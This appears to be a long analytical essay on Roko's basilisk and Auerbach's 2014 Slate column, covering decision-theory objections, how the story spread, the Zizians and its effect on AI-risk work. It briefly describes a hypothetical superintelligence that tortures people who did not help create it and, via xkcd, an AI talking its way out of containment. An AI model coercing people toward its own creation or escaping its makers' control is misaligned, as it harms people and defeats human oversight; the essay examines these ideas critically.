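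Another objection, which does not depend on anyone's willpower, builds on Yudkowsky's 2010 remark about an AI with the opposite wishes. Such an AI might punish people for helping the first one. If the two are equally likely and equally cruel, the threats cancel out and you can do as you like. Philosophers have long objected in the same way that Pascal's wager, the argument that you should worship God because the possible reward is infinite, ignores all the other gods who might exist. Roko accepted in 2020 that the basilisk fails for this reason. The novelist Charles Stross added that if the superintelligence arises from a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself, people alive today have only a remote part in creating it. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

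Auerbach also says that TDT recommends taking only Box B even when you can see that it is empty. This is hard to check because TDT was unfinished, and the result follows more clearly from its successors. The cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends the best overall policy for the situations you might face, instead of the best act in your current one. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, recommends taking one box even when both are transparent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both is the rational choice because it guarantees you $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the people who take one box are the ones who end up rich.

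People who always take one box would rarely face the choice that sounds mad, leaving $1,000 beside an empty box, because they find the box empty only when the predictor has made a mistake. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, they average $990,000, while people who always take both boxes average $11,000. Auerbach describes the one case in 100 where the predictor is wrong. Bensinger worried that articles like Auerbach's would make decision theory look like the hobby of one web forum. That is a little unfair to Auerbach, who had told his readers that Newcomb's problem baffles professionals.

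### Dust specks and the rule against harm

Auerbach uses a 2007 post, "Torture vs. Dust Specks", as the basis for portraying Yudkowsky as someone who would let a few people die for the greater good. The "lot of people" who get dust specks in the post number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes. Yudkowsky does hold that enough specks outweigh the torture, so Auerbach describes the theory correctly.

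But in 2008, six years before Auerbach's article, Yudkowsky had also argued in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" that people should not act on such calculations when they seem to justify hurting innocents. He reasoned that evolution has made people good at finding noble reasons for seizing power, so anyone who concludes that a harmful act would serve the greater good should doubt their own reasoning before they doubt the rule against it. Auerbach doesn't mention the essay, though its argument is very close to his warning about people who believe they have transcended conventional morality.

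Yudkowsky's rule does not remove the worry. He defends it by its consequences, so someone sure enough of being the exception can argue their way around it. He also applied it only to humans, which leaves open that an AI without human weaknesses, the kind of agent Roko had written about, might act on the calculations directly. Auerbach could have found better evidence in the institute's fundraising. According to RationalWiki's editors, the institute used to claim that each dollar donated saved eight lives. At that rate, the $1,000 a donor spends on a holiday could have saved 8,000 lives, which makes a demand for all of the donor's disposable income seem moderate.

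## How the story spread and what it did to the image of AI-risk work

### Coverage before July 2014

People outside LessWrong had been laughing about the basilisk for some time before Auerbach brought it to a mass audience. RationalWiki already had an article on it. In 2012 the New York Observer ran a cover feature on the city's futurists, headlined "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", which repeated a rumour that LessWrong had removed a discussion thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. When a LessWrong member linked to the feature, Yudkowsky deleted the link, called the piece tabloid reporting and said the site did not reward trolling "with publicity or Google rank". Other members objected, and the link was restored with a tag to stop it from improving the feature's search ranking. Meanwhile, at least one newcomer had joined LessWrong because of the feature.

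On 15 June 2014, a month before Auerbach's column, a member of the community weblog MetaFilter posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. The post quoted RationalWiki's claim that some LessWrong users were working out how to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI could not rebuild them and torture the copy. It ended with a joke warning that newcomers to the idea might be "in danger of eternal torture by a Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

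Within 35 minutes, MetaFilter's commenters had made many of the points that journalists would make over the next decade. One described LessWrong as a religion with Yudkowsky as its leader, his Harry Potter fan fiction as its scripture and all-powerful AIs as its gods. Sixty-one people marked that comment as a favourite. Another commenter compared the argument to Pascal's wager and raised the problem of rival punishers. A third doubted that the torture scenario resembled Newcomb's problem closely enough for TDT to apply. One commenter objected that the others were judging a community by its worst episode.

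This makes Auerbach's influence harder to trace. A later writer who opens with a mock warning or compares LessWrong to a church may not have read him, because both jokes were already circulating. Auerbach himself may have seen them on MetaFilter. Slate's *Recently in Bitwise* lists his 21 May 2014 column "Why Has Google Forsaken MetaFilter?", so he knew the site, but there is no evidence that he saw the thread. A later writer's use of his title, his evil AI, his version of the two boxes, or his sentence about several users at the point of breakdown is a better sign of his influence.

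### From Slate to the Met Gala

On 6 August 2014 Business Insider ran "WARNING: Just Reading About This Thought Experiment Could Ruin Your Life". The timing and headline suggest that Slate's success prompted the article, although the warning alone is weak evidence of this.

xkcd's *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) followed on 21 November. The webcomic's main joke is about a different idea of Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligent AI could talk its way out of any box its makers kept it in. The basilisk comes up only in the text that appears when a reader hovers over the picture, which explain xkcd's *1450* reproduces. In it, the cartoonist promises a superintelligence that will punish for ever anyone who has not mocked "the Roko's Basilisk people". Like Auerbach's subheading, this assumes that there is such a group, but it doesn't mention him. Readers who looked up the name probably didn't find his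 column first, either. In LessWrong's thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a member observed that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top of google search".

In 2015 the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for "Flesh Without Blood". She said that an artificial intelligence would torture the character forever, and that the character was also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". Three years later Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in his original post, thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it, and wrote to her. They attended the Met Gala together in May 2018. Grimes said Musk was the first person in three years to understand the joke. If that is even roughly true, Slate's column had not made the basilisk common knowledge among pop audiences.

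The romance gave news outlets a reason to explain the argument again. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, put the word "terrifying" in quotation marks in a subheading and went on to Newcomb's problem, much as Auerbach had, but did not name Slate. Some others do, including Grunge's *Roko's basilisk*, which credits Slate for its account of the users' distress and the ban. A play at a Washington fringe festival took up the subject in 2018, and the 2025 *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" referred to it. Dramatists had little need of Auerbach's article, because a machine that tortures people for knowing about it is already a good premise for a horror story.

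### How one person's nightmares became breakdowns

The claim that the basilisk drove readers to breakdowns grew as writers repeated it.

| Where it appeared | Who suffered | What happened to them | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, 2010 | One person at the institute | Terrible nightmares | Roko |
| Deletion notice, 2010 | At least some readers | Psychological damage | Yudkowsky |
| New York Observer, 2012 | One reader | A nervous breakdown | Rumour |
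| Slate, 2014 | Several users | Nightmares, "the point of breakdown" | Yudkowsky, according to Auerbach |
| Wikipedia, some time later | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns | Yudkowsky, according to Wikipedia's editors |

LessWrong users argued about the Wikipedia version. A former Wikipedia administrator wrote that none of its three cited sources supported it, and called it the result of a game of telephone that had started with Roko's sentence and passed through the Observer. Another user replied that nobody could produce a specific denial from Yudkowsky that would meet Wikipedia's standards for removing the claim. The former administrator answered that editors need strong evidence to add such a claim, not to remove it. That standard is right, because otherwise any rumour that nobody had denied could stay in an encyclopedia.

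But the Observer can't be the whole explanation. It mentioned one reader and cited rumour, whereas Wikipedia's editors mentioned several readers and cited Yudkowsky, as Auerbach did. They certainly knew his column. The former administrator complained that it was the only source they quoted on the argument and on the rationalists generally, and called it a "hit piece". Wikipedia's rules help to explain the choice. They favour published journalism over wikis and forum comments, so Slate was much easier to cite than RationalWiki, even though RationalWiki's editors had the original documents.

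Wikipedia's editors later became more cautious. The March 2026 version of their *Roko's basilisk* notes that others had dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential. Auerbach's sentence continued to circulate without that caveat. Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs quotes it as fact and links to Slate in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay online by April 2026. Brown was attacking *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI will kill everyone unless its development stops.

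Brown argues mainly from chaos, the tendency of tiny differences in a complex system to grow until prediction fails. Nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead, and a human brain is more complicated than the weather. Brown concludes that no AI could accurately simulate past people or foresee how humanity would fight back. This is a serious problem for an AI trying to rebuild a dead donor. It is a much weaker objection to the book, since a chess program can beat you without knowing which moves you will make.

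Brown's argument doesn't depend on the nightmares. He uses the basilisk only as an illustration and grants that some rationalists reject every version of it. But the Slate sentence makes the belief look more common and more harmful than his other evidence does. In July 2026 the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reprinted the passage and asked what had "actually terrorized all these True Believers". Sixteen years earlier, Roko had mentioned only one sufferer, an anonymous colleague.

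### The basilisk as religion

The blogger answered that they feared "a vengeful God casting you into hell". The anthropologist Beth Singler had already studied this resemblance to religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in 2018. Singler treats the affair as a case of implicit religion, a scholarly term for secular commitments that take a religious form. She argues that the basilisk draws on older religious arguments, and that people who expect the singularity to be a being with its own wishes are thinking about it religiously. She finds this significant because most people regard AI research as secular, and because rationalists deride religion and contrast it with their own effort to perfect human reasoning.

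Singler cites Auerbach's column alongside RationalWiki's copy of the post, LessWrong's wiki and Reddit threads in which people tried to defeat the basilisk. She and Auerbach notice much the same likeness to religion but use it differently. When Auerbach writes that believers "bow down" to a machine, he wants readers to conclude that they are being foolish, while Singler's classification leaves open whether they are right. A likeness to religion counts against an argument only if an objection to the religious idea also applies to the argument. This is true of the likeness to Pascal's wager, since the problem of rival gods carries over to rival AIs, but the likeness to hell only makes the idea sound old.

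Auerbach did not originate the comparison with religion. Singler's references include Robert Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* and a 2012 exchange over whether belief in the singularity rests on faith. Others have since made the comparison on grounds that don't depend on the basilisk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommends a talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and complains that nobody can test it by experiment.

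### The Zizians

The most serious case supporting Auerbach's warning about morality is the Zizians, a group named after its leader, Ziz LaSota. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the 2025 book, describes the group as an extremist rationalist cult accused of leading to a string of murders and suicides. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, and quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe she would be tortured until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

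Critics can reasonably see this as what Auerbach feared, a small circle whose reasoning led it to abandon ordinary morality. They have some support from inside the movement. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality (a training organisation close to MIRI), told the Times that expecting AI to bring either utopia or universal death is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

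Defenders reply that the Zizians were a tiny group whom other rationalists had rejected. LaSota and three others had staged a masked protest at one of the Center's retreats in 2019, years before most of the killings. The defenders' reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats LaSota as a typical rationalist. But even a few people can kill someone, so it is less convincing as an answer to Salamon, who was talking about what the movement's ideas can do to a few people.

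LaSota's fear also differs from Roko's. Roko imagined a Friendly AI punishing people who did too little to save the world, while LaSota expected "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" to punish her for trying to save it. Her fear is closer to the unknown variant that Yudkowsky said he had been worried about. The distinction is easy to miss, and in March 2026 Wikipedia's editors still wrote that LaSota believed the basilisk to be real. By November they had changed this to the Times's weaker claim that she was preoccupied with it.

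The Zizian case fits only part of Auerbach's prediction. He was worried about messianic people with "a lot of cash", and the Zizians had very little. The Spectator's reviewer also mentions Caroline Ellison, who read Yudkowsky's fan fiction and ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse. That affair looks more like what Auerbach described, because it involved billions of dollars and talk of doing the most good, but the basilisk played no known part in it.

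### Shorthand for the people building AI

Auerbach's 2014 article mocked an institute that, he wrote, seemed only to publish papers and host conferences. By 2026 critics were using the basilisk against some of the most powerful companies in the world. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko introduces it as a thought experiment popular with "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists" and people in the technology industry, who now "command a critical share of the world economy". He had been thinking about it because two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had written on Twitter that AI might kill everyone.

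Burneko thinks the basilisk works by making people treat an imagined future as settled and then obey it. He accuses people in the industry of doing the same when they warn of extinction but keep building AI, so that the public stops asking whether anyone should build it and asks only how. This is a sharper use of the story than most, and it works even if people at Anthropic don't believe in the basilisk. But he offers no evidence that the argument is popular among them, and one of the two engineers had resigned. His complaint also fits Yudkowsky poorly, who now wants AI development to stop.

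In a 2025 attack on Yudkowsky's book, a New Statesman writer lists Peter Thiel's early funding of MIRI, the basilisk's origin on LessWrong, and the joke about it that brought Musk and Grimes together, and concludes that Yudkowsky is not a serious person. Auerbach had already connected Thiel's money with the basilisk in 2014. The New Statesman writer could do so in a sentence or two because many readers knew the story by 2025.

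### How much the column mattered

No known study isolates the effect of Auerbach's article, and the story's spread had other strong causes. Yudkowsky's ban turned a forum post into forbidden knowledge, which is much more interesting to outsiders than an argument most members rejected. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake", according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. RationalWiki's editors then supplied the documents and, for years, the page that curious people found first. Musk and Grimes brought the story to readers of celebrity news. The basilisk would very likely have become famous without Slate, though perhaps later.

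It is also unclear whether the story made people take AI risk more or less seriously. Brown suspects it made them take it more seriously. He thinks outsiders who hear of the basilisk, even from someone who tells them not to believe it, come away picturing an impossibly powerful AI, and that this "colors their ideas about AI thereafter". The more obvious guess is that people took AI risk less seriously because they associated it with frightened eccentrics.

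Ridicule did not silence the fear. One of the two engineers in Defector's article publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His openness doesn't show what effect the mockery had, since more people might have spoken up, or done so sooner, without it. People may also fear AI while thinking little of those who first warned them about it.

Some critics call people at AI companies weird without concluding that the public can ignore them. Cal Newport's 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* calls Anthropic's employees "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably" and argues that somebody should intervene in their companies.

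If the column did lasting harm to AI-risk work, it was probably among small groups rather than the general public, such as journalists choosing whom to quote, researchers choosing a field, or officials deciding whose calls to return. National polls would barely register a change in groups that small. A better test could be an experiment in which some participants read Auerbach's column and others read an equally long piece on Newcomb's problem. Both groups would then judge the same warning about AI, with Yudkowsky's name on half the copies.
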